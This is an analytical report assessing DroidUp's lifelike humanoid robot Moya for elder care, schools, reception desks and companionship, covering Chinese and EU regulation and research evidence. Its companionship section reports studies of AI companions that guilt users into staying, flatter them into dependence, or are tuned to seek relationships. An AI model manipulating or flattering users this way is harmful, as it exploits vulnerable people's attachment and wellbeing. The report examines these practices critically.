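Maintenance can also end a project after staff have learned to use the robot. Li Chunhong, who runs a social work organisation in Beijing, told *Guangming Daily* that her group had given a voice robot to older residents, who liked it at first. Then it became slow and began to freeze. She learned that it would need repeated upgrades, which could cost more than the robot itself, and it is now kept in a storage cabinet.

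### China's shortage of care workers

China had 323 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, about 23 per cent of the population. More than 44 million older people are fully or partly unable to look after themselves, and the country lacks about 5.5 million care workers, according to *“人力托底、技术拓路”成养老服务供给新方向* (*China Electronics News*, 2026). Some community day centres are fully equipped but cannot open normally because they cannot find staff who will stay.

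These figures explain why DroidUp mentions care of the elderly, but they don't show that care homes want companion robots. Companion robots make up only about 6 per cent of the world market for elderly-care robots, against 60 per cent for rehabilitation robots and 34 per cent for nursing robots, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in RimeData's *智慧养老新时代来临，养老机器人驶入快车道* (2025). They may be catching up in China, where forecasters expect the market for companion robots to grow by about 42 per cent a year and the market for nursing robots by 32 per cent, according to CCTV News' *养老服务机器人如何走进千家万户* (2026).

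Government policy neither excludes nor favours robots like Moya. A national plan published on 23 November 2026 encourages service robots, exoskeletons and other products "suitable for elderly care settings", but does not specify what form they should take. Cheng (2026), in *不追人形网红，养老机器人要走务实路线*, argues that care homes need machines that do one job reliably and that staff can learn quickly. She points out that when a general-purpose humanoid fails beside a frail person, it causes a safety accident, not just a failed demonstration.

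### The government pilot

In May 2025 two ministries invited robot makers and care providers to test products together until 2027. Their announcement, *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知* (Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, 2025), lists dozens of possible jobs for robots. Most are physical or medical, such as moving people, washing them and monitoring their health. But the list also includes conversation in dialect, reminders and group entertainment, which Moya might be able to do.

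The conditions are much stricter than those of a showroom. Makers must test a product for care homes or communities in at least 20 of them, with at least 20 units, for at least six months. A product for private homes needs at least 200 units in 200 households. Makers must also provide and train safety staff, report accidents and write an account of the trial every two months. When they apply, they must forecast what share of their robots will break down and how satisfied users will be.

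Twenty Moyas would cost 24 million yuan at the reported price, about an eighth of the money DroidUp is known to have raised. The ministries offer publicity and possible support but do not specify an amount. DroidUp has not said that it is taking part.

The ministries chose 32 projects on 11 September 2025, RimeData reports. Participants have two years to finish, after which the ministries will check documents, test the products and visit sites, so final results are unlikely before the autumn of 2027. A May 2026 report from the industry ministry's software centre, which helps to run the pilot, gives some idea of how the wider industry is doing. The centre found that some makers put demonstrations ahead of practical use and that many people stop using the products, according to CCTV News.

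Similar problems appeared in August 2026, when nearly 40 companies competed in the dining room, corridors and bedrooms of a working care community in Beijing. Several managers told *Beijing Youth Daily* that obstacles, cramped rooms and residents' habits had exposed weaknesses in their products (*互动陪伴机器人有望成为可靠“养老搭子”*, 2026).

### Guanghua No. 1 and GR-3

Two other Shanghai humanoids show how DroidUp's approach differs from that of makers closer to healthcare. All three robots are 1.65 metres tall.

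| Robot | Weight | Face | Price | Intended care work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moya | about 32 kg | lifelike silicone | 1.2 million yuan (reported) | no tasks named |
| Guanghua No. 1 | 62 kg | animated cartoon | 100,000–200,000 yuan (projected) | helping people out of bed and to the bathroom |
| Fourier GR-3 | 71 kg | expressive, visibly robotic | not announced at its unveiling | companionship |

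Fudan University introduced the robot Guanghua No. 1 in July 2024. Project leader Liu Lizheng told China Daily in June 2025 that robots could technically combine caring tasks with sympathetic reactions in three to five years. The price he gave also depends on mass production. By the balance calculation above, even this heavier robot would tip over when lifting about 52 kilograms, so it could help most adults out of bed only if they bore part of their own weight. The team planned to show the robot in a leading Shanghai hospital by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether they did.

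Fourier started with rehabilitation equipment and presented GR-3 in July 2025 as a companion with a warm feel and an expressive face. Xinhua's *China advances toward scaled commercialization of humanoid robots* (2025) says that Fourier's GRx humanoids were already at more than 300 medical sites and had served over a million patients. The patient count probably includes people who used Fourier's other rehabilitation machines, since it would otherwise mean more than 3,000 patients per site for a very new type of robot. Even so, Fourier has hospital customers and experience with patients, which DroidUp still lacks.

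Neither rival depends on looking human. Guanghua shows 21 emotions on a cartoon-like face. If it sells at its projected price, a care home could buy at least six for the price of one Moya. Samm Sacks of New America told Chan that humanoids in general still have "a long way to go" before people would feel comfortable letting them care for older people or children at home.

### When would Moya become a medical device?

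In China, whether Moya counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The State Council's 2021 regulations define a medical device as equipment or software used directly or indirectly on the human body, mainly by physical means, for certain medical purposes. These include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or relieving disease, and compensating for the effects of an injury.

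A Moya that welcomes visitors or calls bingo numbers would fall outside this definition. But if DroidUp advertised the same robot as a treatment for depression or a way to calm agitation in dementia, it would be claiming to treat or relieve a disease. DroidUp would then have to notify the authorities if they placed the robot in the lowest risk class, or register it with evidence of safety and effectiveness if they placed it in a higher one. Makers applying to the pilot are asked whether their product needs such a certificate and whether they can get it before testing begins.

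Some functions are harder to classify. According to Xinhua, a robot at a community centre in Hefei analyses older people's faces, eyes and small movements and writes a report on their mental state. Moya's cameras could collect similar images. Reporting signs of depression to a doctor comes much closer to diagnosis than greeting someone with "you look cheerful today", which is conversation.

American regulators accepted the social robot PARO as a medical device in 2009. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* (2014), co-written by PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, calls it a "neurological therapeutic medical device". DroidUp would find it difficult to get the same status for Moya because it has no published trial of the robot. It can avoid registration by selling Moya as a greeter or entertainer, but then it cannot use a health benefit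 to justify the price.

### Residents who take Moya for a person

DroidUp intends Moya to pass for human at a glance, and some people with dementia will probably believe that it is human. Others will recognise it as a robot in the morning and mistake it for a nurse in the afternoon. A signed consent form cannot solve this problem, because someone who understood on Monday that Moya is a robot may have forgotten by Tuesday.

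The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robot companions for older people depend on deception and cannot provide real care. But many carers already go along with false beliefs to spare people distress. When Ian James and colleagues surveyed British care staff in 2006, nearly all said they sometimes lied to residents with dementia. If a resident feels calmer with a robot, that benefit is real whatever they believe about it.

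The possible harm from mistaking a robot for a living thing depends on what the person does as a result. Someone who thinks PARO is alive may stroke it and worry that it is hungry, while someone who takes Moya for a nurse may report chest pain to it, lean on it when getting up, or tell it a secret in front of its cameras. So a lifelike robot needs more safeguards than a robot seal, even if both make people equally happy.

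Chinese law lets a guardian, such as a family member, decide for an adult who lacks legal capacity, but the Civil Code requires the guardian to respect that person's real wishes as far as possible. The Personal Information Protection Law also requires separate consent for facial and health data. The Hangzhou researchers explained their study to participants, had them sign a consent agreement and let them leave at any time. Their robots recorded no video and collected no facial data. This would be harder with Moya, which needs its cameras to make eye contact, though it could process the images without storing them.

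A care home should ask residents about using Moya while they can still understand the question, and ask relatives or guardians about those who cannot. Staff should introduce Moya as a robot every time and take it away if a resident seems frightened, even if the family has agreed to its use. A staff member must also be close enough to respond when a resident asks the robot for help, which uses some of the staff time Moya is supposed to save.

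Because DroidUp's faces are interchangeable, people may also be tempted to make Moya look like a dead husband or an absent daughter. A draft of China's rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025, would have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. Zhao Siquan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Li and colleagues that designers should keep human and robot identities clearly distinct. DroidUp could do this by giving Moya visibly artificial skin, like Ameca's grey face, but a care home would then have even less reason to pay extra for a lifelike robot.

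## Could it teach pupils or serve customers?

Moya might help a teacher run a quiz or greet visitors at a front desk, but a screen can do most of both jobs for much less money. In experiments, pupils learn on average only slightly more from a robot than from a screen, and many of the robots tested look like toys. Hotels and shops that tried earlier reception robots often gave them up because the robots misheard people or couldn't answer ordinary questions. Many more humanoids were put to work among the public in 2026, but their makers have published little about how well they serve people.

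### Three education markets

An educational buyer may want a robot that teaches, one that students program, or one that performs and guides visitors in a museum. DroidUp has not said which of these Moya is for, but the company seems closest to programming and performance. Li Qingdu's 2025 list of businesses included "scientific research education", which in Chinese robotics usually means supplying laboratories and engineering courses. DroidUp's robot Xueba 01, a doctoral candidate, sings opera. Coverage of the company names no school where one of its robots teaches.

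Schools have the longest experience with robots that students program. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist at Ghent University, wrote for the OECD that educators have explored this use for over 50 years and that it is an effective way to introduce a range of subjects. Chinese companies now offer humanoids for this purpose. In June 2026 China Daily reported that EngineAI's SA01 had entered school classrooms, where pupils learn to program it. A July press release from AGIBOT (2026) describes the X2 Edu, a 1.3-metre robot that students can take apart and rebuild, with open interfaces for their own software and sensors.

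Moya would be an awkward choice for such a class. Silicone and padding cover the joints engineering students want to see, and DroidUp has not published a programming interface. For the same money, a school could buy 44 of Unitree's cheapest two-armed robots. DroidUp's bare Walker robots would suit this market better.

### Do pupils learn more from a robot than from a screen?

Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues concluded in *Social robots for education* (2018) that robots can improve both what pupils learn and how they feel about learning, and that on restricted tasks robots achieve results similar to those of human tutors. The reviewers attributed this mostly to the robot's physical presence, which a tablet lacks.

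The body looks less important in a newer and larger analysis. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, gathered 146 studies, of which 78 compared a robot with something else. They measured each difference as

d = (average score with the robot − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The last column of the table converts their averages into percentiles, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. It shows where a pupil at the 50th percentile of the comparison group would rank after learning with the robot.

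| Comparison | Average d | Percentile reached |
|---|---|---|
| Robot against no training | 0.75 | 77th |
| Robot against an unrelated task | 0.38 | 65th |
| Robot against a screen or other virtual interface | 0.20 | 58th |
| Teacher with a robot against a human teacher | 0.88 | 81st |
| Robot alone against a human teacher | −0.06 | 48th |

A school that already has tablets would be paying for the robot's 0.20 advantage over a screen, and that figure may overstate the benefit of a robot's body. In three of the four studies where the robot did best against a screen, it also offered more interactive exercises or feedback.

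The result is much more encouraging for robots that assist a teacher, which is how de Winter and colleagues recommend that schools use them. A robot can run drills and quizzes while the teacher helps individual pupils. But these studies compared teachers who had a robot with teachers who did not, so they can't show that a robot helps more than a tablet would.

All the averages need some caution because the researchers included studies that did not assign pupils at random, and gave small studies the same weight as large ones. The average benefit was 0.17 in studies from Europe and 0.53 in those from elsewhere. Papers that a language model rated as more positive about the robot tended to report larger effects. Good results may have made researchers more positive, or researchers who already liked the robot may have been more likely to find benefits.

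The fairest experiments give everyone the same lesson and add a robot for only some. In *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (2019), Paul Vogt and colleagues taught English words to Dutch children aged five and six over seven lessons. Children who used a tablet alone learned about as well as those who used the tablet with NAO, a small humanoid robot, beside it.

In *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors*, Ackermann, Henke and colleagues (2025) studied 56 students, aged almost 18 on average, who used a tutoring program called Betty's Brain. Everyone saw robot characters on the screen, and one group also had a physical robot in the room. Students with the physical robot seemed to enjoy the first half of the session more, though this result depended on the statistical model, and the researchers found no difference in the second half. The physical robot had no statistically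 significant effect on how far students got with the task.

The study could still have missed a moderate benefit. The group with the robot scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, but with about 28 students in each group, a study has the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is around 0.76 standard deviations or larger.

Physical robots did better in other experiments. For *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* (2012), Daniel Leyzberg and colleagues gave people advice on a puzzle through a robot in the room, a video of the same robot or a voice alone. People with the robot in the room improved the most. *Exploring child engagement in a multi-robot tutor-peer learning scenario* cites a vocabulary study with a similar result.

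Leyzberg's robot, Keepon, is small, yellow and shaped like a snowman. So if a physical presence helps, a school can have one without paying for a human face or legs. The toy-like NAO appears in 48 per cent of studies of children and robots, according to *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*. Experiments with these robots offer little guidance on how children would learn from an adult-sized robot that resembles a woman.

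Moya's sociable manner might distract pupils. In Ackermann's experiment, students who rated the robot tutor as more sociable did worse on the task. De Winter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a very social robot taught less effectively than one without the social behaviour. These findings and the uncanny valley give a school good reason to try Moya with a few pupils before using it with a whole class.

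Schools may also hope that a robot will help children get on with others. *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* reports an average benefit to social and emotional skills of 0.33 standard deviations for physical robots and 0.23 for virtual ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison is weak because only eight results came from virtual robots, compared with 158 from physical ones.

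### The screen has improved too

AI tutors can now teach well by text alone. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. An AI model drafted replies in a text chat about mathematics. Human tutors checked each reply before sending it, and approved 76.4 per cent with at most one or two characters changed. Pupils who received these replies did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor.

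Google makes the model. A person checked it throughout the trial, so the trial does not show that software can teach on its own. But the pupils learned without a robot's voice, face or body. DroidUp could install a similar model in Moya, but a school could also run one on the computers it already owns.

A small robot can use such software too. In *Teachy Mini* (2026), 24 participants took a lesson on research methods from Reachy Mini, a desktop robot that costs a few hundred dollars. The researchers compared ordinary software with a version that followed stricter teaching rules and looked up information in documents. Participants thought the second version behaved more responsibly, but they did not learn significantly more from it.

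*The use of social robots in classrooms* (2021), a review of 23 field studies, found that researchers struggled to get robots to interact with children for long periods without human control. The studies did not show that robots taught better than people or other technology.

DroidUp could find out what Moya adds by comparing it with the same AI on a tablet. If the true difference is 0.20 standard deviations, the company would need about 400 pupils in each group (16 ÷ 0.20²) to detect it reliably. A third group with a plain robot would show whether any benefit came from Moya's face or from having a robot in the room.

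### Earlier robots at the front desk

Businesses have tried reception robots for more than a decade, often with disappointing results. The Henn-na Hotel opened in Japan's Nagasaki prefecture in 2015 with a lifelike female robot and a robot dinosaur at reception. In January 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the hotel had withdrawn more than half of its 243 robots. The concierge robot could not answer guests' questions about flights and local sights, and staff had to copy passports because the check-in robots couldn't. A bedroom robot repeatedly woke one guest because it mistook his snoring for a request.

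SoftBank's Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid on wheels, was used in far more places. Banks including Mizuho in Japan and HSBC in the United States had it greet customers and tell them about products. SoftBank made 27,000 of them, a large number for a humanoid at the time but not enough for a lasting business. Reuters reported in June 2021 that the company had stopped production the previous year.

A trial in Edinburgh showed how a robot could fail at serving customers. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University put a Pepper robot in a Margiotta supermarket for a BBC programme broadcast in January 2018. Background noise made it hard for the robot to understand customers, and when someone asked for beer, it directed them to "the alcohol section" without explaining where that was. When the robot offered food samples, it attracted two customers every 15 minutes, compared with 12 for a member of staff.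 The shop ended the trial after about a week.

The lifelike robot Nadine worked as a customer service agent at the insurer AIA before it hosted bingo in a Singapore nursing home. Nidhi Mishra and colleagues examined the customer service job in *Can a Humanoid Robot Be Part of the Organizational Workforce?* (2019), using a questionnaire and customers' written comments. The study deals with customers' opinions of the robot, which don't show how many enquiries it settled without help.

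*Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* (2005) gives better evidence of what happens after the first few weeks. Rachel Gockley and colleagues put a robot receptionist called Valerie, with a face on a screen, at the entrance to a building at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They reported that many people kept using it daily over nine months, but few conversations lasted more than 30 seconds. A simple robot can therefore stay useful after the novelty has gone, but such short conversations give people little time to enjoy the small facial expressions that DroidUp advertises.

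Some owners expected publicity as well as practical help. In 2018 the property company Mitsubishi Estate introduced four of Hitachi's EMIEW3 robots to guide visitors in several languages on the observation floor of a Yokohama skyscraper. The stated aims included looking advanced (Mitsubishi Estate and Hitachi, 2018). The company also tried a tablet on which visitors could talk to an animated version of the robot. Comparing the two would have been a good test of whether people needed the physical robot, but the announcement was made before the robots started work and gives no results.

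Moya has one big advantage over these robots. Language models can now answer a much wider range of questions than the scripts and search software of 2018, so a new robot need not fail when asked about flight times or where the beer is. A kiosk using the same language model could answer these questions just as well, however. The robot must also still hear the question in a noisy room, have access to the right bookings or stock records, and be able to fetch things.

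### Humanoids serving the public in 2026

Service work has become an important market for humanoids. Makers shipped more than 16,000 of them worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Shipment figures don't measure how much customers use the robots after delivery.

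AGIBOT's robots already do the kind of work DroidUp plans for Moya. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, more than 30 of them guided visitors, answered questions and gave demonstrations. AGIBOT also says it has projects with Sichuan Cultural Tourism and Guangzhou Railway that include guided tours and directions. The company doesn't say how many questions its robots answered or what share they got right. A conference also lasts only a few days and attracts people who want to see robots.

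Other Shanghai companies also want to sell robots for the same jobs. In July 2025, Shanghai Xinfu Technology presented humanoids for museum guidance, front desks and acting, according to China Daily's *Shanghai firm builds humanoid robots for diverse roles* (2025).

The most detailed results come from a convenience store in Shanghai, where six AGIBOT G2 robots worked from 10 a.m. on 2 November to 10 a.m. the next day. The G2 has arms but moves on wheels. 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026) reports 1,730 completed tasks:

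| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Receiving customers | 683 |
| Restocking and checking shelves | 277 |
| Fetching and handing over goods | 369 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving breakfast | 126 |

That is one task per robot every five minutes. Reception accounts for nearly two-fifths of the tasks, but Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, describes this category as greeting or serving customers, so a simple hello may count as a task. He also asks how much the robots did independently. The test differed from a normal day in a shop because AGIBOT broadcast it live, with presenters and technical experts on hand and influencers playing difficult customers.

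Two robots failed AGIBOT's assessment. One left the shop after finding a full rubbish bin in its way and did not return to its post. The other did not restock goods on its own initiative as they sold, according to InternetUA's *У Китаї шість роботів замінили працівників магазину на добу* (2026). The company deserves credit for disclosing these failures.

Businesses can also design a shop around the robot. Galbot, another Chinese maker, opened a nine-square-metre shop in Shanghai in January with a robot as its only employee. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (2026) describes a customer asking for a cola and the robot taking one from the shelf. A vending machine can also sell a cola, but it can't chat with the customer or recommend another drink.

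Mitsubishi Estate used robots as guides in 2018 and is now testing humanoids to carry things at its Tokyo headquarters. The trial began on 16 November and will run until the end of February 2027. SecurityLab's *Офисный планктон, подвинься* (2026) reports that two AGIBOT models deliver documents, move objects and push trolleys among office workers. In a public demonstration, one stopped at once when a person stepped in front of it. Some tasks still require remote control, and the company has not disclosed how many robots are taking part or what share of the work they do alone.

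The trial also shows why buyers should check a maker's specifications. AGIBOT said in its July release that the walking A3 Ultra can carry five kilograms per arm and work for up to eight hours. SecurityLab gives one kilogram and four hours for the robot in Tokyo. Different hands or batteries might explain the gap, and the release's phrase "combined operating time" may include a battery change. But a customer who planned shifts around AGIBOT's figures would need twice as many robots or frequent charging breaks.

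KEENON Robotics, which says it has deployed more than 100,000 service robots, uses humanoids only for jobs that call for arms. According to its *Global Commercial Service Robot Shipments Leader KEENON Puts Humanoids to Work* (2026), humanoids do jobs such as making drinks and folding laundry, while specialised machines handle frequent deliveries and cleaning. By that standard, Moya's unproven hands are a serious weakness. Property owners may also be hard to persuade. *Humanoid Robots Are Here. Commercial Real Estate May Not Need Them* (Getlen, 2026) reports that humanoids attract more curiosity than any other new technology in commercial real estate but could end up unused.

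### A museum information desk

DroidUp has named museums among the places for robots like Moya. The table lists some likely requests at a museum desk and what each would require.

| What the visitor wants | Could a kiosk or phone help? | What a body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, prices or today's events | Yes | Nothing |
| The way to the toilets | Yes, with a map | A pointing arm |
| An answer in another language | Yes | Nothing |
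| Advice on what to see in an hour | Yes, and the visitor can keep the list | Perhaps a friendlier manner |
| Help finding a distant gallery | Partly, with directions | A guide to follow |
| A wheelchair or an audio guide | It can pass on the request | Hands to fetch it |
| Help with a lost child or an illness | It can call staff | A person's judgement |

The first four probably make up most of a desk's work, and a kiosk can handle them all. Visitors may understand Moya's pointing more quickly than a map, if it points accurately. Moya could help with the fifth by walking, but a wheeled robot would do as well on a flat floor. In 1998, Sebastian Thrun and colleagues used a wheeled robot, Minerva, to guide visitors round the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington. The last two require skilled hands or a member of staff.

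Guiding visitors would also take Moya away from its desk. Suppose the gallery is 100 metres away and Moya walks at 0.8 metres per second, a careful pace in a crowd. The round trip takes just over four minutes. If 20 people an hour come to the desk, one or two will arrive while Moya is away. The museum would need a second robot, a kiosk or a person to serve them.

Errors in understanding questions and in answering them would also compound. If Moya understood 90 per cent of questions and answered 95 per cent of those correctly, about 86 per cent of visitors would get the right answer. About 23 of 160 visitors in an eight-hour day would not. On a kiosk or phone, people can read the software's interpretation of their question and correct it. DroidUp could add a screen to Moya's desk for this, but visitors might then look at it instead of the robot.

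Moya may still be better at getting people to ask questions. Someone who dislikes touch screens might happily speak to a robot, and a child might ask it about a dinosaur. In the Edinburgh trial, however, the robot attracted fewer people than an employee did. A museum could test this by putting the same AI on a tablet beside Moya, as Mitsubishi Estate did with EMIEW3, and counting how many people use each in the first and eighth weeks.

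### Cameras and faces in public places

A business that puts Moya in its lobby also puts cameras there. Moya can make eye contact without identifying anyone. To greet a returning customer by name, it has to identify the person, which Chinese law regulates much more strictly.

The Personal Information Protection Law allows organisations to install cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and only with clear signs. Organisations may use the images for another purpose only if the people in them give separate consent. It is unclear how regulators would apply a rule about installed equipment to a robot that walks around and looks at people to talk to them. A museum would be wise to ask regulators before buying one.

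More detailed rules on face recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need for the technology, and it can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. It needs a parent's or guardian's consent to process the face data of a child under 14. The data must normally stay on the device unless the person separately agrees otherwise. This last rule could be a problem for Moya if its vision software runs on remote computers.

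Once an organisation has stored face data on 100,000 people, it must register with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days. A museum that recorded 1,000 new faces a day would reach that number in 100 days. The museum could avoid most of these duties by having Moya follow faces without identifying them and delete the images immediately, since the robot doesn't need to recognise visitors to direct them to the toilets.

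### Reading emotions in Europe

DroidUp would face another restriction if it exported Moya to the European Union. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

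Moya could still teach in a European school, but it could not look at pupils' faces to judge whether they were bored or anxious. The law lets software detect an obvious expression, such as a smile, but not infer from it that a pupil is happy. Moya could also respond to a written message such as "I'm confused", because text alone is not biometric data.

Shops and museums would have more freedom to use emotion recognition on their customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover this use, though the AI Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires operators to tell people about them. But a shop is also a workplace, so if Moya stood beside a human receptionist, its software would have to avoid analysing that person's emotions.

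For a European school, DroidUp would probably have to switch off the parts of its DroidSoul software that respond to emotion. The school would then be paying for a feature it could not legally use in full.

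## What would it mean to sell Moya as a companion?

DroidUp would mostly be selling companionship to institutions, where many people would share one robot. It is aiming Moya at businesses, and few households could pay 1.2 million yuan. Talking to an AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a while, but trials lasting several weeks have found little lasting benefit, and some users become attached. Nobody appears to have tested whether a lifelike body improves or worsens these results. New Chinese rules on emotional AI would probably apply to Moya in a care home but not at a museum desk.

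### A shared robot or a private one?

Li Qingdu gave the clearest answer in July 2026, when he said Moya was mainly for business customers, in luxury reception, healthcare companionship, "education and growth", and entertainment based on well-known characters (Hu, 2026, *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots*). The education use may also be companionship, since ITBear describes the robot in that role as a patient listener that gives teenagers company and emotional support.

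In April, eWeek wrote of "owners" who choose Moya's hairstyle and body shape, and BGR's *This New Chinese Robot Brings The Uncanny Valley To Your Home* suggested that the robot might reach households one day. Neither article quotes anyone at DroidUp offering to sell a Moya to an individual, and the company reportedly thinks home use is two to three years away. A Moya would cost the average employee of a private Chinese company more than 17 years' wages. UBTech is seeking private buyers much more directly, with a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan for its U1, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Lifelike Emotional Companion Bots Go on Sale*.

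A private owner could talk to Moya alone every evening. In a care home with 30 residents, a robot that worked eight hours a day could give each resident 16 minutes a day, often with other people listening. Residents would be less likely to become dependent on the robot, but also less likely to form anything like a friendship with it. A resident who grows fond of the robot also has no say in whether the home keeps it.

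### Do AI companions relieve loneliness?

AI companions seem to reduce loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after a short conversation with one. The effect was about as large as that of talking to another person, while watching online videos did not help. In a separate week-long study, the companion kept reducing loneliness from day to day. But the relief after a chat may be gone by the end of the day.

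Longer trials have been less encouraging. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion bot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) that the bot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. With about 91 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 standard deviations or more (√(16 ÷ 91)), so it could have missed a small benefit or harm.

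In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot in Reducing Loneliness over Time?* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had about 300 first-year university students spend two weeks texting a student they didn't know, texting a supportive chatbot or writing a short daily journal. Texting another student reduced loneliness, but the chatbot did no better than the journal. This result may not apply to a housebound person of 85, who has far fewer chances to make friends than a new student does.

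In the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its users, who numbered more than 3,500. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment. After a month, people still wanted the AI's company, but the researchers found no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A developer can therefore make a companion more attractive without making it better for its users.

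In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues gave 981 people a text or voice version of ChatGPT for four weeks. The voice versions, which are closer to Moya, at first seemed better at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. The heaviest users were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

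*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for company reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively and had little support from other people. This is worrying because companions are supposed to help people who lack support, though the survey can't establish that using the service caused the lower well-being.

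An AI could damage friendships by always taking the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again. DroidUp wants Moya to respond to emotion, and would have to make sure that it can sympathise with a resident who is angry with her daughter without agreeing that the daughter is heartless.

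### Does a body change the effect?

All these experiments used software on a screen or a phone. To learn what a body adds, researchers would have to put the same AI in a phone and in a lifelike robot and follow the users of each for months. No published trial appears to have done this.

Shorter experiments suggest that a body makes an AI more engaging. In *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (2015), Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments and found that a robot in the room was generally more persuasive than one on a screen, and that people responded to it more positively. Being in the room could therefore help a robot persuade someone to phone a friend, but also to keep talking to it.

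Touch may matter as well. Kwan Min Lee and colleagues compared physical and virtual versions of the same robots in *Are Physically Embodied Social Agents Better than Disembodied Social Agents?* (2006). People felt more strongly that they were with a social being when they could touch the physical robot. When they couldn't touch it, having a body made the robot seem less social. Lonely people responded more strongly than others. The results support DroidUp's decision to make Moya pleasant to touch, but the experiments were small and measured first impressions, not loneliness over time.

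段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that a body might even weaken attachment, because users can imagine whatever they like about a voice or a line of text, while a physical machine limits what they can imagine. They think the risk rises again for very realistic robots, particularly ones made to look like a specific person. This is an opinion about psychology from lawyers, but it is plausible, because users can forget that a chatbot is a machine more easily than they can forget that a robot with clicking joints is one.

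The best evidence about living with a companion robot comes from machines much smaller than Moya. The University of Florida's *The benefits and drawbacks of human-robot companionship* describes a study of people who owned Eilik, a desktop robot. Some grew bored with it, then became interested again when they showed it to friends. One person lent it to a friend overnight and felt better for having made the friend happy. In these cases the robot gave people something to do together, which is a promising sign for a Moya that several people share.

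Monash University plans to follow about 18 Australian households with home robots for three to five months. The study will be too small to measure an average effect on loneliness, but long enough to find out who still uses the robot after the novelty wears off.

### The case for a companion robot, and the case against

A companion robot would do the most good for somebody who would otherwise spend the day alone. Even a brief improvement is worth having if it comes every afternoon. But a person would be better company and might cost no more. Moya's estimated yearly cost of 360,000 yuan would pay for about 8,000 hours of work at the average private-sector wage, or four full-time jobs. A care home might still prefer the robot if it has advertised those jobs and can't fill them at any wage.

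Robots are also patient. Moya could listen to the same story fifty times without becoming irritated, and a shy person might practise a difficult conversation with it. But it would be less available than DroidUp's vision implies, because it has to recharge and serve other people. Someone who can't sleep at three in the morning would find it easier to talk to an app, which is just as patient and costs very little.

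Dependence is a more serious worry. People also depend on pets and friends, which is normally fine, but dependence becomes harmful when the companion crowds out other relationships or its maker exploits the attachment. Some companies already exploit it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. In around two-fifths of the farewells, the app used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these tactics kept people chatting for longer.

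DroidUp would have less reason to use such tricks if it sold Moya to a care home for a fixed price than if it charged by the hour, sold extra features to residents or reported "engagement" to the home as a measure of success. A care home could reduce the incentive to use them by judging Moya on how often residents talk to each other.

Critics also object that a companion robot deceives people by pretending to care. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes a promise that a rival product "will love you unconditionally". No one can know that any robot now on sale loves anyone, so a buyer who believes the promise has been misled about what they are paying for. Defenders usually reply that most adults know they are talking to a machine and enjoy it anyway, as they enjoy a film.

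In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher is fairly relaxed about robots that display feelings they may not have, but he considers it a kind of betrayal if a robot hides something it can do. By this standard, Moya's smile is a minor problem. It would be much worse if Moya looked away, as a polite person might, while its cameras kept recording. Kurt Knutsson, the technology journalist quoted by Financial News, similarly warns that machines designed to blend in with people could lead to surveillance, emotional manipulation and unauthorised data collection.

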